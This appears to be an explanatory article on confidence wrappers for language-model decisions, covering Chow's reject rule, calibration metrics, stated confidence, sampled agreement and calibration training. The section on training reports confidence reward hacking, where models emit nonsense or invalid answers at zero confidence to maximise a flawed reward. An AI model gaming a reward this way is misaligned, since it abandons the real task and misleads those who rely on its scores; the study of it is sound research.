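# Calibrated confidence for language-model decisions: when to act, reuse a plan, escalate or fall back

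## What a confidence wrapper does and how its quality is measured

Developers increasingly use the text that language models produce to control other software. For example, a model may pick the department to handle a customer's message, decide whether to issue a refund, or choose the next command for a program to run. Often nobody reads the choice before the software carries it out. Some choices are wrong, and the wrong ones are usually worded as fluently as the right ones, so developers need a rule for deciding which to trust.

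A confidence wrapper is code that surrounds the call to a language model. It estimates the probability that each answer is right, compares that probability with a threshold, and then accepts the answer or does something else. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers were designing machines to read printed numerals. A conventional classifier computes a probability for every option, but a language model writes text, so the wrapper has to get the probability by asking the model for it, repeating the question, or reading the probabilities the model assigned to its words.

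The model's documentation gives developers little of this information. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, so developers who build a wrapper have to measure that on their own cases.

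### The parts of a wrapper

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a tablet arrived with a cracked screen. The model's prediction is "send a replacement", one of the actions the shop allows. The wrapper gives this prediction a confidence, say 0.85, and accepts it if the confidence is at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the wrapper accepts the prediction, and the order system carries out the action by booking a replacement. If the confidence were 0.70, the wrapper would use the fallback instead, which might be asking the customer a question or adding the case to an employee's queue.

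Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the same sequence in general form in *Confidence as Control*, a survey of how systems use confidence. A system scores some unit under consideration (an answer, a tool call or a whole run), optionally transforms the score, and applies a policy that turns the result into an action. They call any such score "confidence", from a word's probability to a grade given by another model, and note that these scores serve the same purpose but have no shared meaning as probabilities. A developer who sets the threshold at 0.80 because four right answers in five would be good enough is assuming that answers scored 0.80 are right about 80% of the time, and has to check that.

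A wrapper also depends on the information in the model's output. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for declining. A case can be ambiguous, as when a customer with two open orders writes "cancel it", or it can be novel, unlike anything in the training data, such as a question about a product the shop launched yesterday. An ordinary classifier's probabilities reflect ambiguity but carry little information about novelty, so a wrapper that relies on them alone can accept an unfamiliar request with high confidence.

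The word "margin" has two meanings in this design. The top-two margin is the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best options, which the wrapper computes for each request. A larger gap is a reason to accept. If the model gives "replacement" 0.48 and "refund" 0.45, the top-two margin is 0.03, so the model barely favors replacement. If it gives "replacement" 0.48 and spreads the rest evenly over eight other actions, at 0.065 each, the top-two margin is 0.415, although the top probability is the same. The safety margin is the extra confidence the developer requires above the break-even point, where accepting and declining do equally well on average, to allow for error in the estimates. A larger safety margin makes the wrapper stricter. With break-even at 0.80 and a threshold of 0.85, the safety margin is 0.05 for every request.

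### What the confidence has to predict

A wrapper can help decide when to act on an answer, when to reuse a stored plan, and when to escalate to a stronger model. Each of these decisions depends on the probability of a different event.

When the decision is whether to act, the event is that the answer is right. Somebody has to define "right" so that an employee can apply the definition afterwards. In the shop, it might mean that company policy prescribes a replacement for this damage, which is a stricter test than whether the customer complained again.

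A stored plan is a list of steps that solved an earlier request, kept so that the system does not have to repeat the reasoning. For example, the assistant might have saved its steps for the cracked tablet (check the order date, request a photograph, book the replacement) when a second customer reports a cracked phone. Confidence in reusing the plan should be the probability that the old plan fits the new request. A plan that worked the first time can fail because the phone is past its return date or because the shop has changed its policy, and the 0.85 attached to the original answer does not account for either possibility.

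Escalation usually happens in a cascade, a sequence of models from cheap to expensive in which a case moves to the next model when confidence is low. In the simple form that *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses, the cascade keeps the answer of the first model whose top probability is high enough. This needs no retraining and often works about as well as more elaborate schemes. But that probability estimates only whether the small model is right, and a developer paying for a second call wants to know whether the stronger model would do better. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) therefore estimates the probability that the small model is wrong and the larger one right. The difference matters for requests that are hard for every model. If the customer left out the order number, both models will be unsure, and paying for the expensive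 one adds no information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for agents, systems in which a model works through many steps with tools. It separates how likely a run is to fail from whether intervening now would change the outcome.

A score that matches the frequency of one event can be badly off for another, so each event needs its own labelled cases. To test a confidence score for acting, the developer checks the answers. For plan reuse, the developer runs old plans on new requests and checks the results. For escalation, the developer runs both models on the same requests.

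### Chow's reject rule

The accept-or-decline rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters uncertain, so Chow's 1957 paper let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. A simple scheme near the start of that paper, similar to the later top-two margin, rejects a character whenever the second-highest score exceeds a preset fraction of the highest. Chow returned to the subject at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

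For an observation x, m(x) is the probability of the most likely class. Chow's rule accepts that class when m(x) ≥ 1 − t and rejects the case otherwise, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that follows from the relative costs of an error and a rejection. No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer cases, because m(x) is the probability of classifying x correctly, and so a rejection removes the most error where m(x) is lowest. In character recognition, rejected characters went to a second scan or a human inspector. The machine would have read some of them correctly, and Chow noted that the number of errors avoided seldom equals the number of rejections.

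Under this rule, the decision depends only on whether m(x) is above or below the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, and learning that the probability exceeds 0.88, or even 0.96, doesn't change the decision. Chow assumed, however, that the probabilities were exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class instead. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) notes that communication engineers called a rejection an erasure. Machine-learning papers now call the approach abstention, selective classification or selective prediction.

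### Calibration and its error

A developer needs a batch of checked answers to measure how far a real score departs from Chow's exact probabilities. Suppose the support assistant answers 1,000 requests, stating one of five confidence levels each time, and employees check every answer. The numbers are invented. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at each row's confidence.

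| Stated confidence | Requests | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.080 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.114 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.147 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.179 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.200 |

The assistant is right 800 times, an accuracy of 0.80, while its mean confidence is 0.85. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. With perfect calibration, answers given at 0.95 confidence would be right 95% of the time. Here every group is less accurate than its confidence, by 3 percentage points at 0.95 and by 15 at 0.55.

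Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses those gaps into one number by averaging them, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = (500 × 0.03 + 200 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.15) / 1,000 = 0.05

In this example, ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy because the assistant is overconfident in every group. If it were underconfident in some groups, those gaps would offset the overconfident ones in the overall means but would still add to the ECE.

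Chow showed in 1970 that if the probabilities are exact, one can calculate the error rate from the rejection curve alone, without checking any answers. When every request is accepted, the error rate is one minus the mean confidence. The assistant's confidence is miscalibrated, so this formula gives 150 errors, whereas the employees found 200.

ECE values from different papers are hard to compare. Real confidences take many values, so they must be sorted into bins, and the choice of bins changes the result. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, use 15 equal bins and warn that ECE comes out too high when bins hold few cases. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version to avoid binning. Other work reports a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps more weight. For the assistant, it would be 0.059.

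A more basic limit, as Brom and Weigang insist, is that calibration describes groups of answers and doesn't show whether any single answer is right. The 500 requests at 0.95 could consist of 400 password resets with 388 right and 100 refund disputes with 72 right. The group would still be right 92% of the time, but a wrapper that trusts the 0.95 on refund disputes would be wrong on 28% of them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a low calibration error on a benchmark guarantees nothing about the sub-populations that matter in deployment.

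### Discrimination and the Brier score

If all the assistant's confidences were replaced with the constant 0.80, there would be one group with an accuracy of 0.80, and the ECE would be exactly zero. The constant would have a lower ECE than the original scores, but it would be useless for choosing which requests to accept, because any threshold up to 0.80 would accept all 1,000 and any higher threshold would accept none.

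The constant lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The assistant's 800 right and 200 wrong answers form 160,000 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 102,325 of them and ties in another 32,600, so AUROC is (102,325 + 16,300) / 160,000, or about 0.74. The constant ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. Brom and Weigang measured AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 for typed decision models, which return a probability for each option they are given and write no text.

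In real training, too, one of the two properties can improve without the other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. ECE fell, which on its own would have looked like success, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few habitual values until the average matched its accuracy, but had not learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

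The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The assistant scores 0.1405 and the constant scores 0.16, so the Brier score sensibly ranks the assistant as better, reversing the ECE ranking. Replacing each stated confidence with its group's observed accuracy would remove the assistant's calibration error but improve its score only to 0.137. Most of what remains comes from right and wrong answers sharing the same confidence level, which changing the level's value cannot fix. Some papers, including Brom and Weigang, sum the squared differences over every option instead of scoring only the chosen answer, so their scores are not comparable with these.

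### Coverage and selective risk

Developers can choose a threshold by comparing coverage, the share of cases the wrapper accepts without further help, with selective risk, the error rate among those accepted cases. At a threshold of 0.85, the assistant handles 700 requests alone and gets 80 of them wrong, for a coverage of 0.70 and a selective risk of 0.114. The other 300 go to the fallback. The model had 180 of those right, so employees spend time on them without improving accuracy.

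As the threshold rises, avoiding each further error requires declining more requests. Declining the 50 requests at 0.55 removes 30 errors, fewer than two requests per error. Also declining the 200 at 0.85, which leaves only the top group, takes five requests for each error removed. Chow found the same pattern in the optimal rule, where the first rejections are the most effective and the last errors take a great many rejections to remove.

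If the probabilities are exact, selective risk can never exceed one minus the threshold, which also follows from Chow's analysis. At a threshold of 0.95, the assistant should therefore err on at most 5% of the requests it accepts, but it errs on 8%.

How much that matters depends on how the developer sets the threshold. A developer who picks 0.95 from a table like this one because an 8% error rate is tolerable needs only a good ranking, which Hendrickx and colleagues note is often enough for a rejection rule. But if the developer calculates the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, they are treating 0.95 as a probability, and the three-point shortfall becomes an error in the decision rule.

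## Asking the model how confident it is

The model wrote the support assistant's confidence levels, from 0.55 to 0.95, because its prompt asked for them. Many papers call this verbalised confidence. It is the easiest signal for a wrapper to get, because it arrives in the same response as the answer and works with any model that returns text. But stated confidence is generated text like the rest of the response, and its calibration depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and how the prompt asks for the number.

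### Ways of asking

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), a Khan Academy study of automated marking, used a typical request for confidence. The model read a student's conversation with a chatbot and returned, in this order, a short justification, a verdict on whether the student had met a criterion, and a whole number from 0 to 100 in answer to "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" Burleigh put the number last so that the model would commit to a verdict before rating it.

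When the model chooses from a fixed list, the prompt can ask for a probability for every option. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions and rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1. For the cracked tablet, the wrapper would then receive 0.48 for "replacement" and 0.45 for "refund", which gives it the margin between the top two options as well as a confidence.

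A developer can also take the model's answer and ask, in a second call, how likely it is to be true. This probability is called P(True). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with asking for confidence alongside the answer, using 99 trivia questions. With the second call, DeepSeek Flash's mean confidence was far too low, at 0.776 when 90.9% of its answers were right. Its ECE was 0.133, against 0.029 for confidence stated with the answer. For Claude Sonnet 5, the second call ranked answers slightly better (AUROC 0.959 against 0.937) but was slightly worse calibrated. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the Sonnet differences could easily be chance, but DeepSeek's 13-point shortfall is too large to be.

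*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user. Pasting the assistant's proposed action into a new user message for the second call may therefore lower the confidence score for reasons unrelated to the customer's request.

Rewording the confidence question can change the score even when the answer stays the same. Meyer and colleagues asked about each answer again in two equivalent ways, once with a rephrased question and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rewording the prompt would change how 40 to 90 of the shop's 1,000 requests are handled. A threshold chosen for one wording therefore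 needs to be tested again when the wording changes.

The choice of scale has a smaller effect. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better for every model. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about correctness the confidence captured, with 1 as the ideal. The shorter scale raised this score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help either, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top.

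Verbal labels are even coarser than numbers. With three labels, a developer has only two places to put a threshold. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to express confidence in several formats and tested it on mathematics. AUROC was 0.74 with the labels low, medium and high, 0.79 with a digit from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with a probability.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can be asked for their confidence before or after they reason. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities that these two reports estimate. Before reasoning, the model has only the question, so its confidence should be the share of its attempts that would succeed. Afterwards, it should be the probability that this particular answer is right. If the assistant gets a refund calculation right seven times in ten, it should report 0.7 every time before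 reasoning, then more than 0.7 after reaching a right answer and less after a wrong one. A wrapper needs the later estimate to decide whether to accept an answer, but can use the earlier one to help decide whether the model should attempt the request at all.

### Early findings

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models could sometimes judge their own answers through P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct, and sometimes estimate P(IK), the probability of knowing the answer before attempting the question. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that in instruction-tuned models, a written confidence number could work better than the probabilities the model assigned to its words. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models were systematically overconfident and that their stated confidence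 was weak at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Burleigh reports the AUROC as 0.513 for GPT-3, barely above chance, and 0.627 for GPT-4.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that raw models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and training on human ratings worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so optimising a model for benchmark scores rewards guessing.

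*Humanity's Last Exam* (Scale AI, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions, produced the largest early calibration errors. At first publication, every model tested had a root-mean-square calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%. By August 2025, the errors ranged from 34% to 89%, and the best accuracy was about 25%. These figures are hard to apply elsewhere because a question generally qualified only if several leading models had failed it, and selecting questions this way makes models look overconfident.

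Discrimination has improved considerably since then. Dai and Wang measured AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88 for the six models they tested, averaged over tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Overconfidence has been harder to reduce, especially on hard questions.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic problems from the American law-school admission test. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But on the science and reading questions, where the models did well, all except the smallest were underconfident. On the logic problems, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, they tended to be overconfident. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

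The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables. The models' average confidence rose from 34.2% for the 1-year range to 80.5% for the 20-year range, a smaller increase than in the correct figure, which rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

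Five of the 11 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were reasoning models. On LifeEval, their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Their mean ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150. We can't attribute the whole gap to reasoning, because the groups also contained models of different sizes and generations. The difficulty of a LifeEval question is also unusually easy to judge, because the prompt specifies whether the guess must fall within 1 year or 20. The support assistant gets no such indication from a customer's message of how hard a refund dispute is.

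The hard-easy effect is a problem for a wrapper, whose purpose is to catch the hard cases. If a developer sets the confidence threshold using a month of mostly simple requests, it will let through more errors when requests get harder.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote themselves and kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some questions required mental simulation of moving objects or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model went through the questions three times.

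Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for best at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

An accurate model can easily beat random guessing. A stricter baseline is a constant confidence equal to the model's own accuracy, a, which has a Brier score of a(1 − a). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so the constant would score 0.143. The model scored 0.103, which shows that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, for which the constant scores 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore improved on the constant by much more than the model's did, even though their Brier scores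 were nearly identical.

Within each family and generation, the larger model scored better. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at standard and high effort. However, the benchmark scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, and OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often refused to look up words in books, mostly on copyright grounds. Their scores and rankings therefore partly reflect copyright policy.

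Burleigh's marking study is closer to the work a wrapper does, with one narrow yes-or-no decision repeated 2,100 times. Three expert markers judged every case, and the majority verdict counted as correct. These are the results for the three small models that stated a confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Distinct confidence values | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 13 | 0.042 | 0.857 |
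| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.882 | 36 | 0.073 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.895 | 3 | 0.097 | 0.678 |

Flash-Lite's confidence averaged 0.994 on cases where the human markers agreed and 0.980 where they split, a gap too small for a threshold to be much use. ECE alone doesn't reveal this problem, since Flash-Lite scores only a little worse than GPT-5.4-nano on that measure. Haiku's average confidence fell from 0.909 to 0.833 between the same two groups. Within the 213 split cases, even Haiku's confidence was a weak guide to which answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.620, although the majority verdict is itself doubtful in those cases.

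Evidence on more recent models is limited, but two studies from autumn 2026 cover opposite ends of the difficulty range. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia study, Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.048 when it stated its confidence with its answer. The researchers had to correct the marking by hand to get a fair figure, because automatic scoring had rejected several right answers over differences such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". The corrections raised Sonnet's measured accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92. A confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so developers should check apparent high-confidence errors before concluding that the model is overconfident.

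Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. They excluded 13 problems, mostly because they were already solved or badly posed. The model settled 9 of the other 87 (10.3%), while its mean stated probability of 0.617 implied about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 0.5 for every problem.

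The model's confidence estimates still helped to rank the problems. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but this figure is rough because there were only nine successes. The design also made overconfidence more likely. The model chose problems it had given high estimates, which favours overestimates, and it stated its confidence before attempting them. A support assistant rating an answer it has already written has an easier job. Even so, nobody should expect a newer model to state reliable probabilities on unfamiliar, difficult work.

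### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Companies that build models can train them to state better numbers. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In the scheme from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the score combines correctness with a penalty for miscalibration:

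reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at confidence 0.9 but only 0.01 at confidence 0.1. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is highest, at p², when it states exactly p. Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by answering correctly more often.

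Small changes to the formula can remove the incentive to answer well. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the result confidence reward hacking. Suppose the reward is the penalty alone, −(c − z)². The best expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be either right or wrong. The model can easily get this maximum by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. When the authors trained Qwen 2.5 3B with this reward, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

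Keeping the correctness term but doubling the penalty makes the best expected reward 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model then does better to give up and state zero confidence on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions from which they had removed some of the source passages. Compared with training for correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 0.21 to 0.10 on the hardest questions and from 0.63 to 0.53 on the easiest. With the original formula, both figures stayed about the same. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one of the mathematics sets, so a developer who tested only on similar data could miss the problem.

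A low calibration error doesn't show that a model's answers are correct. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with a logarithmic penalty reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00 by always choosing an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the squared penalty, the model kept an accuracy of 34.4% and had an ECE of 0.02.

Even a sound reward works poorly on confidence values that the model rarely states. Wang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B became better calibrated but no better at telling right answers from wrong. They traced this to what they call the confidence prior, the distribution of stated confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B and two other small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also clustered at high values.

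Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only when the model states it. Training pushes the model toward a given value with strength π(u − J), where π is the probability that the model states the value, u is the expected reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. If the model states 0.30 once in a thousand responses, π is 0.001, and training hardly moves it toward 0.30 even on questions where 0.30 would be right. This effect appeared on two mathematics tests, where accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

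The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The base model answers each question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The model trains on equal numbers of examples at each target value. It learns what confidence to give from all the examples, but learns the reasoning only from those with right answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight other tests, mostly factual questions and reading.

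| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, no further training | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.642 | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.653 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then the same reward | 0.672 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

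The calibration reward produces most of the improvement in calibration on mathematics, and CalibSFT adds to it without reducing accuracy. All the training questions were mathematical, and the improvement only partly transfers to the other tests, where the best version still had an average gap of 18 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

Finlay and colleagues also improved the training by having the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning. They scored the first number against the share of repeated attempts that succeeded, and the second against the result of the attempt the model had just made. On a mathematics test, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than that of the best method using a single confidence number.

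These experiments used models of roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Developers who rent a model usually can't repeat the training, and makers seldom publish calibration figures that would indicate whether they did similar training themselves.

### When stated confidence is usable

Stated confidence is a reasonable first choice for a narrow, repeated decision if the developer has tested the same model and prompt on labelled cases. Claude Haiku met this standard in the marking study. The evidence supports using the number to rank answers more strongly than it supports treating it as a probability, particularly on hard requests. A model's reputation is a poor substitute for the test, since Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models at the time, came last in ConfidenceBench.

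A developer can quickly check a confidence score without labels by running the prompt on a hundred or so recent requests and counting how often each value appears. If nearly all the answers share one value, as with Flash-Lite's three values close to 1, the score varies too little for a wrapper to use. A wide spread doesn't guarantee a useful score, since GPT-5.4-nano used almost three times as many values as Haiku but ranked its answers less well.

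Some models fall in between, giving the top value to a large share of their answers. No threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group, so the group's error rate limits what the wrapper can achieve. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of the questions in Dai and Wang's study and was right on 79% of those, so even the strictest possible threshold would accept answers with a 21% error rate. The support assistant has a milder version of the problem, with an 8% error rate at its top value. The developer should therefore label a sample of the top-value answers as right or wrong. If their error rate is tolerable, the wrapper can still use stated confidence to screen out answers with lower values. If it is too high, the wrapper needs another signal, such as agreement among repeated answers.

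## Measuring agreement among repeated answers

A wrapper can also get a confidence score by sending the model the same question several times. If the support assistant proposes a replacement for the cracked tablet in seven of ten answers, the sampled confidence in that action is 0.7. Like stated confidence, this works with any model that returns text, but every extra answer requires another call.

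### From repeated answers to a score

Repeated answers can differ only if the model chooses its words partly at random. Developers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, so ten answers would nearly all match, whether or not they were correct. The studies in this section used temperatures between 0.5 and 1.

Next, the wrapper groups the answers that mean the same thing. This is easy when the model picks from a fixed list of actions, because it only has to compare names. With free text, a common test is whether each answer implies the other. "Send a replacement tablet" and "ship the customer a new tablet" pass this test. "Send a replacement once the broken tablet arrives" implies that the shop will send a replacement, but the reverse isn't true, so it goes in a separate group. The wrapper then takes the answer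 from the largest group and uses that group's share of all the answers as the confidence.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to get better answers. They reasoned that a right answer can often be reached in several ways, while mistaken lines of reasoning are less likely to produce the same answer. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy also rose with agreement, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

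### Semantic entropy

The largest group's share ignores how the other answers are distributed. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account:

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the assistant's ten answers split into seven for a replacement, two for a refund and one asking for a photograph. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

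The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ. When seven agree, the sampled confidence is 0.7, but the entropy is 0.61 if the other three agree with each other and 0.94 if those three differ from each other too. Entropy isn't a probability, so a wrapper that uses it needs labelled cases to map a value such as 0.80 to an accuracy.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, weighted each group by the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers. They found that counting answers, as above, worked about as well. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy calculated without grouping by meaning scored 0.691, because it counted different wordings of one answer as disagreement. Grouping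 can also fail, as in one example where the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

### How much ten samples can tell

The share of matches among ten answers is only an estimate of the true share, which is what an unlimited number of answers would give. Seven matches out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.89 for the true share, while 70 out of 100 give a narrower interval of 0.60 to 0.78. Even ten matches out of ten leave some doubt, since a true share of 0.74 would produce them about one time in twenty.

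Sampling error matters most near the threshold. Suppose the wrapper accepts an action when at least eight of ten answers agree. A request whose true share of agreeing answers is 0.7 should fail, but it would pass about 38% of the time. The same customer message could therefore go straight to the order system one day and to an employee the next.

These intervals describe only how well the sample measures the model's tendency to repeat an answer. Drawing more samples can't establish how often the repeated answer is right.

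### Is agreement calibrated?

On small reasoning models, agreement can be much better calibrated than stated confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tested nine open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. The confidence in each answer was the share of 100 further answers that matched it. This gave an average ECE of 0.090 and an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.268 and 0.635 for stated confidence, even with the best of ten prompts.

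Agreement was much better calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.037) than on factual questions (ECE 0.144). One likely reason is that faulty calculations can produce many different numbers, while a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found agreement to be a far less reliable sign that an answer was right. Fifty-three students on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question per run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time, and its ECE was 0.41. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often and were slightly more accurate. When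 the prompt asked GPT-4.1 mini for step-by-step reasoning, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

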